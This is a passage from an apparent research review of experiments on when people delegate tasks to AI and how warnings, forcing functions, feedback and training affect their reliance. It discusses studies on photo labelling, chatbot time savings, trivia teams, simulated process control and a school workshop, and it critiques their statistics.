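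The program's confidence matched its results almost exactly, an advantage that not every AI shares. Its scores implied that it would get 76.9% of the photos right, and it got 77%. It also coped fairly well with unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers lowered the photos' resolution, its accuracy fell to 54%, but letting it delegate to people still added as many as nine points.

The advice to delegate when unsure also suits this experiment better than most work. If a person would get a photo wrong anyway, handing it over can only help, because nobody has to check the program's label before it counts. Someone who is unsure how to write a contract is usually also unsure whether the AI has written it properly, which is why one developer interviewed by Bastos and Ribeiro followed the opposite rule. Among the 20 professionals studied by Ma and colleagues, the one least comfortable with delegating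 was a designer doing unfamiliar data science. Ma and colleagues describe the distress of such a person, who has to rely on the AI's judgement for lack of their own. With good metaknowledge, that designer would know that they could not do the task, but they still would not know whether the AI could.

### Expecting AI to save time

Delegating a photo took one click, but using a chatbot means writing a request and reading the reply, and people seem to underestimate how long that takes. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 participants in all, of whom 307 appeared in two of the samples. The experiments used 12 pairs of tasks, each with an easier and a harder version, and people could do any of the tasks unaided in under five minutes. In one pair, the easier task was to add 27 and 56, and the harder one was to add seven numbers.

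In the first experiment, 498 people each did four tasks with a chatbot (GPT-4o) directly below the answer box. They were free to ignore it, and they used it on 47% of tasks. A separate sample read the same tasks and said whether they would rather do them alone or with AI. They chose AI for 33%. The gap was wider on the easy tasks, where 20% chose AI and 38% used it. For five tasks, an average of only 2.3% of the separate sample chose AI, but 21% to 54% of the people who did those tasks used it, including more than half of those asked for another word for "enjoy."

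The experiment shows that the average forecast was lower than the average use. It cannot show that any individual misjudged their own habits, because the predictions and the behavior came from different people. One group was also only imagining a task, while the other had a chatbot in front of them. Yu and colleagues counted a single prompt as AI use, but some participants only wanted to check an answer they already had or were curious about what the chatbot would say. The 47% therefore overstates how often people handed over the task itself.

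The second experiment tested whether using AI was worth it. The researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to do four tasks either alone or with the chatbot. A sample of 600, including the 307 people who took part in both, predicted how long the tasks would take each way. The average times in seconds were:

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| Working with AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
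| Time saved by AI | 55.7 | 7.5 |

The measured saving was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People predicted their own speed accurately, and nearly all of their error came from expecting the AI to take half as long as it did. The workers who labelled photos, by contrast, knew how accurate the program was but misjudged their own accuracy. The two groups may differ because people have years of practice at adding numbers and writing thank-you notes, but few have ever had to find out which dog breeds they can tell apart.

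People spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing the prompt and 37.6 seconds reading the response. A more capable model would not much reduce the time spent writing the prompt. The two steps together took about 86 seconds, compared with 94 seconds to do the task by hand, so having to redo the work by hand more than about 8% of the time would have erased the average saving.

AI made people slower on the easy tasks, which took 70.2 seconds with it and 60.2 without. Naming the color that comes from mixing white and black took about 35 seconds longer with the chatbot. AI saved time on six of the 24 tasks, including 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 81 seconds on rewriting a muddled paragraph. The people working alone could not copy and paste, which may have exaggerated AI's advantage on tasks like rewriting.

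People who overestimate the time AI saves may still have good reason to use it. They may accept ten extra seconds in exchange for less work, and people assigned to the chatbot reported less effort than those working alone (1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale). The prediction sample had expected a drop of 0.90 points, but the actual drop was 0.62. In the first experiment, where people chose for themselves, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who did not (2.11 against 1.99). That comparison is weaker because the people who turn to AI for a task may be those who find it harder. The evidence that people overestimate the time saved is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they would be better off doing these tasks alone.

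Trying the AI did not correct people's expectations. In the third experiment, each of 592 people started by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The questionnaire group used AI about as often as the group that had started alone, so the difference came from having used AI rather than from having worked alone. Those who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

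Yu and colleagues measured this minutes after the first tasks, and inertia could explain much of it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports a similar drift. With each successive task, the odds that participants would choose a stronger form of delegation rose by 22%, although their trust in the AI showed no such trend. These participants only stated what they intended to do, and their choices did not affect the next task. They may have been getting tired or learning how the task worked.

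Feeling satisfied with an AI's help does not show that it helped. In the study by Ma and colleagues, professionals who were more comfortable delegating were also more satisfied with their use of AI (a correlation of 0.53) and rated their own success higher (0.45), but their work was no better.

### Learning from an AI's record

People might choose better if they found out quickly whether the AI had been right, as they do in competitive trivia. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, played 24 games alongside AI teammates drawn from 16 systems. A moderator read out each question as a series of clues, from the most obscure to the easiest. Any player could interrupt with an answer, and the AI teammates could do so without asking anyone. A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer could lose the team 5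 points and barred the whole team from that question.

Before any question, a team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. Muting was a form of abstention, because the team had to decide before knowing what the AI would answer. During one question, an AI heard a clue about a large-headed man with a multicolored top hat and interrupted with "Willy Wonka," at 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted it at once. (In another part of the game, teams saw the AI's suggestions before giving their own final answer. That was an adoption decision.)

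The study counts 387 delegation decisions, one for each recorded response to these questions, and about 150 decisions to mute. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active throughout. Those teams gained 79% of the points they could have gained by muting with advance knowledge of every question and every AI answer. They did this even though only 9% of mutings came at the best possible moment, because a team that mutes a bad teammate a few questions late still avoids the losses that teammate would have caused in the rest of the game.

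Feedback after each question may explain this better result. The players heard every answer an AI gave and learned whether it was right. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they muted it. They also muted up to 30% more on topics that AI handled badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let it answer on literature and military history.

Their choice of teammates showed the same learning. Before playing, teams took turns picking AI systems, which they knew only by nicknames such as "Magicarp." By the end, they tended to prefer the systems that earned the most points, with a correlation of 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 in the online one. With only eight systems in each tournament, the online correlation was not statistically significant.

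Feedback, however, made little difference to people labelling photos. In a third experiment by Fügener and colleagues, with 289 workers, about half saw their own answer, the program's answer and the correct one after every photo. They labelled 54.4% of the photos correctly and delegated 12.4%, while workers who got no feedback labelled 53.4% correctly and delegated 12.0%.

The two groups needed to learn different things. A trivia team had to decide whether an AI teammate was good enough to keep, and could judge this directly from its record of right and wrong answers. The workers already knew the program's overall accuracy. They had to judge whether they could label the next photo themselves, and learning that they had confused two breeds of dog would hardly help them with a photo of a boat. Feedback probably helps people judge an AI's reliability in general, or on a broad topic, before it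 helps them judge a single task.

The photo experiment was also a weak test of feedback. Fügener and colleagues ran it during the pandemic, when they think online workers took less care. Accuracy was about 20 points lower than in their earlier experiments. Half of the workers who got feedback delegated at most one or two of the 100 photos.

The trivia players had advantages besides feedback. They had from one to more than seven years of competition experience, they cared about winning, and they could discuss with teammates which AI to trust. Gor and colleagues did not randomly withhold feedback from some teams, so they cannot say how much it contributed. The 79% figure is an estimate, because nobody can know whether a human teammate would have answered correctly if an AI had not interrupted with a wrong answer. It also leaves out the bonus questions that a correct answer unlocked.

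### Carrying expectations between tasks

An AI's past accuracy is a good guide only to how it will do on similar tasks. People use the same chatbot to correct an essay, plan a trip and identify a plant, and its accuracy can vary widely between them. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people judge an AI's accuracy separately for each kind of task in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants answered ten questions about grammar, ten about travel plans and ten about pictures, in varying order, with help from a simulated AI. The researchers set its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures.

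Before each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing the AI's answer. After each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy on the first task did not predict its accuracy on the second.

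They also learned slowly within each task. Probability theory gives a rule for revising such an estimate:

new estimate = (n₀ × starting estimate + correct answers seen) ÷ (n₀ + answers seen)

Here n₀ measures how firmly the person holds her starting estimate, counted in past answers. Biswas and colleagues worked it out by asking people how one more right or wrong answer would change their estimates. Suppose someone starts the grammar questions believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. She then sees it get three out of ten right. Her estimate should fall to (7 + 3) ÷ 20, or 50%. Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the rule. A shift that small would leave her at 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy.

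Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they felt confident in themselves. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire initially gave higher estimates of the AI's accuracy, but their scores did not reliably predict whether they delegated. People who know more about AI may expect more from it without being more selective about when they use it.

Biswas and colleagues treat judging the AI afresh on each task as the rational standard, but carrying over some expectations is sensible, because a real chatbot's success at one task is at least weak evidence that it will do well at another. The simulated AI's performance had no such connection between tasks, and participants were not told this. Its accuracy in each subject was also the same for every participant, so the experiment cannot separate people's reactions to a 30% success rate in grammar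 from their reactions to grammar itself.

That defense is weaker when people have plenty of direct evidence about each task. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 people predict how much water two invented crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, participants got useful advice to watch the wind and ignore the temperature. For the hard crop, they had to work out the pattern themselves. They studied the AI's errors on each crop over 20 past rounds and then did ten practice rounds with feedback. In ten more rounds that counted towards their pay, they made their own predictions and then decided, for each crop, whether to use the AI's prediction instead, without seeing it.

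For some participants, the AI predicted both crops' needs as well as anyone could. For others, it was just as good on the easy crop but made large errors on the hard one. Those errors should not have affected decisions about the easy crop, but delegation of that crop was 35% in the second group, compared with 46% in the first. In another version of the experiment, with rarer but larger random variation in the crops' needs, the rates were 41% and 52%.

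By contrast, errors on the easy crop raised delegation of the hard crop from 71% to 82% in the second version, which surprised the researchers. Participants trusted this AI less overall but had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop, perhaps because its weakness on one crop made it look like a specialist in the other. In the first version, delegation of the hard crop fell from 78% to 73%, which was not a significant change. A visible failure on one task can therefore make people use AI less or more on another, even when it gives them no reason to do either. The two crops were very similar tasks, though, and people may find it easier to judge an AI's spelling separately from its travel advice.

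Language models' successes can also mislead people about what else the models can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalize to other questions after seeing a model get something right or wrong, across 79 tasks from two standard collections of AI test questions. People generalized consistently enough that software could predict their expectations.

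The models' real abilities did not follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to use them for. When people see a model answer impressive questions, they are more likely to rely on it for others, including some it will get wrong. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the newer models that Kelly and colleagues tested were still uneven. Vafa and colleagues studied people's expectations about models and did not observe anyone delegating real work.

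### Where people use AI too much and too little

All of these experiments measured accuracy, points or time. None included a task that participants needed to practice or were not allowed to delegate, so they cannot show how often untrained people delegate such tasks. For the tasks they did include, the results are fairly consistent about when people delegate too much or too little.

People who feel competent at a task use AI too little when it is more accurate than they are. When the AI's predictions for the easy crop were as good as possible, they missed by about 2.5 units on average, while participants' own predictions missed by 8 or 9. Each unit of error cost participants money, so they should have delegated every time, but they did so only about half the time. On the hard crop, where they were much less confident, they delegated between 71% and 78% of predictions to the same AI. Participants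 had already made their own predictions, so delegating saved them no work, whereas an office worker with a dull report to write has a stronger motive to delegate.

Knowing something about the task also protected people from a bad AI. When Erlei and colleagues made the AI err on the easy crop, participants who could beat it delegated 10% to 20% of the time, while those who did worse than the AI still delegated about 55% of the time, as they should have. On the hard crop, the AI's errors made participants delegate less whether or not they could beat it. This supports the view that people need to understand a task to know when to do it themselves, even though the same understanding can make them too reluctant to use a good AI.

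Overuse is most evident on quick tasks when a chatbot is at hand. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, AI slowed people down by 10 seconds on the easy tasks and, by subtraction, saved them about 25 seconds on the harder ones. If the harder tasks count as suitable for AI and the easy ones as unsuitable, people delegated 57% of suitable tasks and 38% of unsuitable ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.48. People who only stated a preference chose AI for 46% of suitable tasks and 20% of unsuitable ones, a d′ of about 0.74. These figures are rough because they pool many people and because AI also slowed people down on a few of the harder tasks. They suggest that having the chatbot in front of them made people more willing to use AI on both kinds of task but no better at telling which tasks were suitable.

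Even the trivia players erred in both directions. They muted an AI teammate too late in 73% of cases, often after it had lost them points, and too early in 18%. The early mutings were further from the best moment than the late ones. They came almost ten questions too soon in a game of twenty, so the team lost whatever the AI would have contributed in between. (The paper also says the average muting was 3.4 questions too early, which is impossible if only 18% were early and by that margin.) The only team that lost points by muting was a strong one that had muted its AI teammates too readily.

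## Does learning to check AI answers teach people when not to use AI?

Researchers have found ways to make people more careful with AI answers, but there is no good evidence that this also teaches them which tasks to keep for themselves. This is mainly because most of the experiments give every participant an AI answer, whether or not they would have asked for one.

The usual design comes from research on how people take advice from one another. In the judge-advisor framework, as Ibrahim and colleagues describe it, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) applied this design to language models. Participants answered a question on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o regardless of their answer, and then answered the question again. Some questions were logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school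 admission test. Others asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar.

Recording two answers lets researchers measure how far the advice changed someone's mind. Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds 600 jellybeans, the AI suggests 800 and she settles on 700. Her *weight of advice* is the share of the distance she moved towards the AI's number:

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer) = (700 − 600) ÷ (800 − 600) = 0.5

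After a participant answers a multiple-choice question and sees the AI's answer, researchers record whether she switches to it. They exclude cases in which her first answer matched the AI's, since she may have agreed with the AI without relying on it. The remaining cases show how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. If researchers assign a warning or an explanation at random, they can also tell whether it changed either rate.

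This design can't show whether participants are good at judging when to delegate to AI, because they get its advice on every question, even when they would rather not use it. They can ignore the advice, but only after doing the task themselves and reading the AI's answer.

She also can't predict from the questions when the AI will fail. Bo and colleagues decided at random whether each participant would get good or bad advice on a given question. This is a sensible way to study reactions to advice, because it keeps bad advice from clustering on the hardest questions. But the same question could come with good advice for one participant and bad advice for another, so even someone with perfect judgement about when to delegate couldn't have told from the question which they would get.

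The gap is easy to miss because the field also uses "delegation" for decisions to adopt an AI's output. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants chose before seeing the AI's answer, but the paper's definition of delegation also includes "accepting an inline code suggestion," which means adopting output the person has already seen. Someone looking for research on delegation will therefore find many studies of adoption.

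### Making people think first

One of the best-known remedies for over-reliance on AI is making people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors pause before acting on a first impression. They call these measures *cognitive forcing functions*.

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 participants pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the simple versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing versions made people answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button if they wanted to see the suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues credit earlier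 work for the idea of asking people to answer first.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people much better at resisting wrong suggestions, though on meals where the AI was wrong they still did worse than people who had no AI. Their overall results did not improve. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so accepting every suggestion would have given them 75% accuracy overall. The figures imply that forcing lowered their accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72% to 67%, apparently because they rejected more of the good suggestions along with the bad ones.

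The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit varied with how much participants enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it more chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For the rest, the figures were 6% and 3%, which was not a significant difference. Participants also tended to do best on the AI's wrong suggestions with the versions they liked and trusted least, so users may switch such a feature off.

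The version with the button comes closest to recording a delegation decision, because people chose whether to see the AI's suggestion. But Buçinca and colleagues measured people's answers, not how often they chose not to click. Clicking also delegated very little, since participants still had to choose both ingredients.

Answering first also takes longer than working without AI, because the person does the whole task by hand and then spends more time asking and checking. The extra time can be worthwhile when a second opinion is valuable, as with a medical diagnosis, but the main reason to delegate a routine report is to save time.

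### Explanations, stated confidence and warnings

Designers add explanations to AI advice hoping that people will notice faulty reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely read the explanations closely and instead take their presence as a sign that the AI is competent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a test in which some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others also saw separate advice for each type of data the AI had used, an explanation in words, or both. Appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed correct advice and overrode wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both additions.

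The improvement came from people following the AI more often. The groups did not differ in how well they told correct advice from wrong advice. Across all groups, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so they rejected about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice. They could tell the two apart a little, but they would have scored higher, at 75%, by accepting everything. If the AI had been wrong most of the time, the same additions would probably have made their decisions worse.

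Bo and colleagues compared three other changes, with 400 participants in all. One group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer at the end, reminding them to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted in red or pink the words that the model had generated with low probability. A fourth group got the reasoning without the final answer and had to work that out for themselves. On the LSAT questions, the groups reacted as follows:

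| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how well each group told good advice from bad. It is the same index as the d′ for delegation, applied to answers instead of tasks. Highlighting and leaving out the answer both significantly reduced the share of bad advice people followed. They also seem to have reduced the share of good advice people followed, though that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad, from 1.17 to 1.62.

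The evidence that a one-line reminder helps is weak, though one would be easy to add. On the jar questions, none of the three changes improved the ratio. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this kind, counting three ways of defining reliance on the jar questions, and only the disclaimer's result on the LSAT questions was significant (p = 0.04). One such result in 12 could easily arise by chance. The groups' final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

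Every group in that experiment, including the one given ordinary advice, had to answer the question first. The results therefore show what a warning adds for people who have already thought about it. They may not apply to someone who opens a chatbot before trying to answer.

Stating the AI's confidence has not worked well in these experiments. Buçinca and colleagues tested one simple version that showed a percentage whenever the AI was unsure, and it did no better than the explanation alone. A confidence figure can help only if it is informative. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, the AI's confidence was little better than chance at indicating who was right when humans and AI disagreed.

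### Training people on failures

These interventions all change what a person sees while deciding, whereas training has to change what the person does later, without a reminder. Some of the best evidence about training predates chatbots and comes from research on industrial control rooms.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also check the instrument readings themselves. The researchers warned all of them that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also failed during training, missing two of ten faults.

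In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The students who had experienced failures had also been checking the instruments more often while no alarm was sounding, about 19 times a minute against 14. After a single failure, the other students did almost as well. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of them overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures before the test.

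Students who had experienced missed alarms learned to watch for them, but the training made no difference to how they treated the aid's diagnoses. When the aid named the wrong fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with about the same proportion in each group. Both groups had been checking only about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis.

Seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis does help people catch later ones. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a similar simulation with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a false diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the other 44. It made no significant difference whether the aid had given five or twenty correct diagnoses before the final false one.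 Of the 11 students who followed the final diagnosis, five had looked at every reading needed to show that it was wrong, so teaching people to look at the evidence does not guarantee that they will take it in.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough scrutiny, in novices or in experts. Some trained students in the two simulations still made the error, which is compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate. But the simulations suggest that training can make the error much rarer, at least on the same day and for the same kind of failure. In both simulations, the aid gave its diagnosis unprompted, so the students never decided whether to ask for one.

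### A workshop for pupils

In the most relevant recent study of chatbots, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school took a two-hour workshop on using language models. The workshop explained how the models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then discussed common faults in AI answers. Finally, small groups were each given a goal and a prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary. None of these exercises used the science problems that came later in the study.

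Two days after the workshop, 76 pupils who had attended it and 40 who had not each worked through six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that three of the six prompts left out something important. They chose whether to use the suggested prompt or write their own, judged the chatbot's reply, asked follow-up questions if they wished, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

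Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's reply was correct also corresponded more closely to the quality of the prompt. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, slightly higher than the other group's 10.3.

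It is less clear that the workshop taught them to recognize a poor prompt. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts, 74.4% against 79.2%. Their average d′, which measures how well they told good prompts from poor ones, was 0.53, against 0.28 in the other group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a general reluctance to accept suggested prompts.

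Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed. The scores of pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own fit this explanation well. In the untrained group, these pupils scored about 4.3 points lower on those problems than on the ones where they kept the good prompt. Workshop pupils showed no such drop, which suggests that they wrote better replacements. The difference in follow-up questions also fits, but it covers only pupils who had already accepted a poor prompt, and the workshop had changed which pupils did so.

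The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomizing individual pupils, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the science session, and 19 who did not finish all six problems. The study did not measure effects beyond two days. A short lesson in an Estonian trial brought no benefit. Both that trial and Chiang and Yin's literacy intervention tested how people respond to AI advice.

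Pupils chose a prompt before seeing any output, but they did not choose whether to use the chatbot. A pupil who could have solved a problem faster alone had no way to show it. Clerc and colleagues list "deciding when not to use AI at all" among the important skills that neither the workshop nor the measurements covered.

### Would better checking improve delegation?

Catching errors could improve later delegation decisions. A woman who keeps finding that a chatbot misreads figures in photos of receipts may eventually stop giving it receipts. To learn this, she has to connect the errors with a kind of task and remember the connection when a similar task comes up. Biswas and colleagues found that untrained people learn this slowly. From checking, she also learns only how often the AI fails at the tasks she delegates, not whether there are other reasons to do a task herself.

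Getting better at catching errors could also make her delegate more, because she feels safe handing over anything she can check. Sometimes she would be right to. In the earlier example, a 30-minute task takes 5 minutes to ask for and has to be redone 30% of the time, which adds an average of 9 minutes. If checking takes her 20 minutes, using AI takes 5 + 20 + 9 = 34 minutes on average, so she should do the task herself. If a course teaches her to check in 12 minutes, the average falls to 26, and she should delegate it. A higher delegation rate after training is therefore not necessarily a sign of over-reliance.

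Training can also make a task no longer worth delegating. If she used to check this task in 10 minutes, delegating it was worthwhile. If she spends 18 minutes checking after taking a course, the total rises to 32 minutes, and she should do the task by hand. She may not realize this if the course covered only checking.

Her confidence may not reliably show whether she has become better at checking. On the LSAT questions, Bo and colleagues found that people's confidence in their answers rose more when they made the wrong choice about the AI's advice than when they made the right one. The disclaimer was again a partial exception, because people who saw it and followed the AI gained less confidence from bad advice than from good. Nobody in the experiment could delegate a later task, so it can't show whether misplaced confidence leads to bad delegation.

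The spacecraft simulations come closer to testing transfer. An operator who doesn't watch the instruments until the alarm sounds has delegated that job to the aid before it has produced any output. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by their group in which students met false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the instruments any more closely between alarms.

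This is weak evidence against transfer, because the result came from an exploratory analysis and the alarm had given those students no reason to distrust it. Bahner and colleagues consider such specific learning desirable, because people should keep relying on a reliable function when a different one fails. They conclude that operators need to experience each function's failures separately in training. If the same holds for chatbots, learning to spot invented legal citations will not teach someone to avoid giving the AI arithmetic. A course would then have to include failures from every kind of task it was meant to affect, which is difficult because people use chatbots for almost anything.

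People need to know their own abilities to decide both whether to ask an AI and whose answer to trust, so improving that knowledge might help with both decisions. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which bringing people's self-confidence into line with their ability led to more rational reliance and better-matched delegation. But researchers use the word "delegation" loosely, so the citation alone does not establish that people got better at choosing which tasks to delegate before seeing an answer.

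No published study appears to have measured how people decide whether to use AI and whether to accept its answers, both before and after teaching them to check those answers. Gor and colleagues recorded both decisions by the same trivia players but did not train them, and they note that researchers rarely study the two together.

Such a study would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give people a set of tasks, only some of which suit a fixed AI system, and let them choose which to delegate. They could separately test how well people judge the system's answers. They could then randomly assign half of the participants to a course in checking answers and the other half to an unrelated course of the same length, and repeat both tests with new tasks. The checking course should not mention which tasks to delegate, because any improvement in delegation might then come from that advice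 instead of from practice in checking.

The study would have to be larger than most of those described here. With ten tasks of each kind and 100 people in each group, the difference between the groups' average d′ for delegation would have a margin of error of at least ±0.18. An improvement of 0.25, which Clerc and colleagues observed for prompts, would be barely large enough to detect.

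## Can people be taught which tasks to keep for themselves?

A short lesson can change how much people delegate, but there is little evidence that it makes them better at choosing what to delegate. In one experiment, people were trained to recognize which topics an AI was bad at, then decided, question by question, whether to let it answer. Only half of them drew the right lessons, and even they gave the AI almost half of the questions it would get wrong.

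### A lesson about people and AI

The most encouraging result, at first sight, comes from an image-labelling experiment. In *AI Knowledge*, Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023) showed eight photographs to 111 online workers. For each photo, the workers chose one of five labels and decided whether their own answer or an image-recognition program's answer should count. They did not see the program's label before deciding, so this was a delegation decision. They had to pick a label even when they delegated, so delegating saved them no work.

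About half of the workers read a short lesson before they began. It described people as good at complex perception and social situations, but prone to overconfidence and to favoring evidence for what they already believe. It described AI as good at finding patterns and learning from data, but limited by the categories and conditions of its training. These workers then summarized the lesson in two sentences. The rest received no lesson.

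Workers who had read the lesson delegated 62.3% of the photos, compared with 48.2% in the other group. Pinski and colleagues report this difference as significant at the 1% level, although the averages and standard deviations they give imply a p-value closer to 2%. At either level, the lesson probably made people delegate more.

Delegating more was right in this experiment because of how the researchers had chosen the photos. They tested 50 on a small group and kept the eight that people found hardest. Workers labelled only 28% of these correctly, when guessing would have given 20%. The program correctly labelled 78.1% of the larger collection. Someone who delegated every photo would have scored above the average of either group. No photo was easy enough that keeping it would have shown good judgement. Pinski and colleagues leave easy tasks to future research, but they expect that people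 who care only about accuracy should never delegate such tasks if the AI sometimes errs.

The program probably did much worse on these eight photos than on the whole collection. Workers who delegated more scored higher, and the researchers' regression implies a gap of about 21 percentage points between delegating everything and delegating nothing. Adding that to the 28% that people managed alone gives the program an accuracy of about 49%, or four of the eight photos. This estimate is rough because people who delegated a lot may have differed in other ways. If it is right, delegating was useless on about half the photos, and a perfect judge would have recognized them. The published results average each worker's choices over all eight photos, so they can't show whether the lesson helped anyone tell those photos from the rest.

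### Did the lesson make choices more consistent?

Pinski and colleagues also claim that the lesson brought people's choices into line with their own opinions. Workers rated from 1 to 7 how well each photo suited a human and how well it suited an AI. The researchers then tested whether these ratings predicted delegation more strongly among workers who had read the lesson. Pinski (2024) reports the figures in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, a dissertation that includes the experiment. Each cell below shows the change in the delegation rate, in percentage points, for one extra point of rating, followed by the standard error.

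| Rating | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Suits a human | −8.2 (7.6) | −9.9 (4.8) |
| Suits an AI | +8.5 (5.9) | +10.1 (5.4) |

The two columns are almost the same. Pinski reports that both differences are statistically significant but does not give the test values. The usual test divides the difference between two slopes by its standard error. For the first row, that gives

z = (9.9 − 8.2) ÷ √(7.6² + 4.8²) = 1.7 ÷ 9.0 ≈ 0.2

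and the second row also gives about 0.2. A significant result would need a value of about 2. The claim may rest on the fact that the first slope was significant in the lesson group and not in the other. That can easily happen when researchers measure two nearly equal slopes with different precision, and it doesn't show that the slopes differ.

Averaging also hides which photos each person delegated. Suppose a worker thinks that four photos suit the AI and four do not, and she delegates the four that do not. Her average ratings and her delegation rate would be the same as if she had delegated the other four. The analysis can therefore show that people with a higher opinion of the AI delegated more overall, but not that anyone delegated the particular photos they thought suited it.

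The lesson also barely changed the ratings. Workers without it rated the photos 5.5 out of 7 for how well they suited a human, and workers with it rated them 5.3, although both groups got nearly three-quarters of them wrong. The lesson covered overconfidence but did not noticeably reduce it. Fügener and colleagues had traced poor delegation to this kind of weak metaknowledge, and the lesson was partly meant to correct it. The simplest explanation of the results is that the lesson lowered people's threshold for delegating. The warning about AI errors had the opposite effect on Ben, who delegated less but chose no better.

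It is also unclear whether the lesson improved anyone's score. Pinski and colleagues showed that, across all the workers, those who delegated more were more accurate, but they did not compare the accuracy of the two groups. If the regression applies, delegating 14 percentage points more would raise accuracy by about 3 points, or one more photo right for every four people.

Workers who read the lesson delegated more photos but, unexpectedly, said they were less inclined to keep using AI. Pinski suggests that too much information may have put them off. In another experiment in the dissertation, a learning app called AiLingo improved adults' knowledge of AI and made their attitudes towards it more positive. That experiment measured what people knew and intended, but not which tasks they went on to delegate.

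### Teaching people where one AI fails

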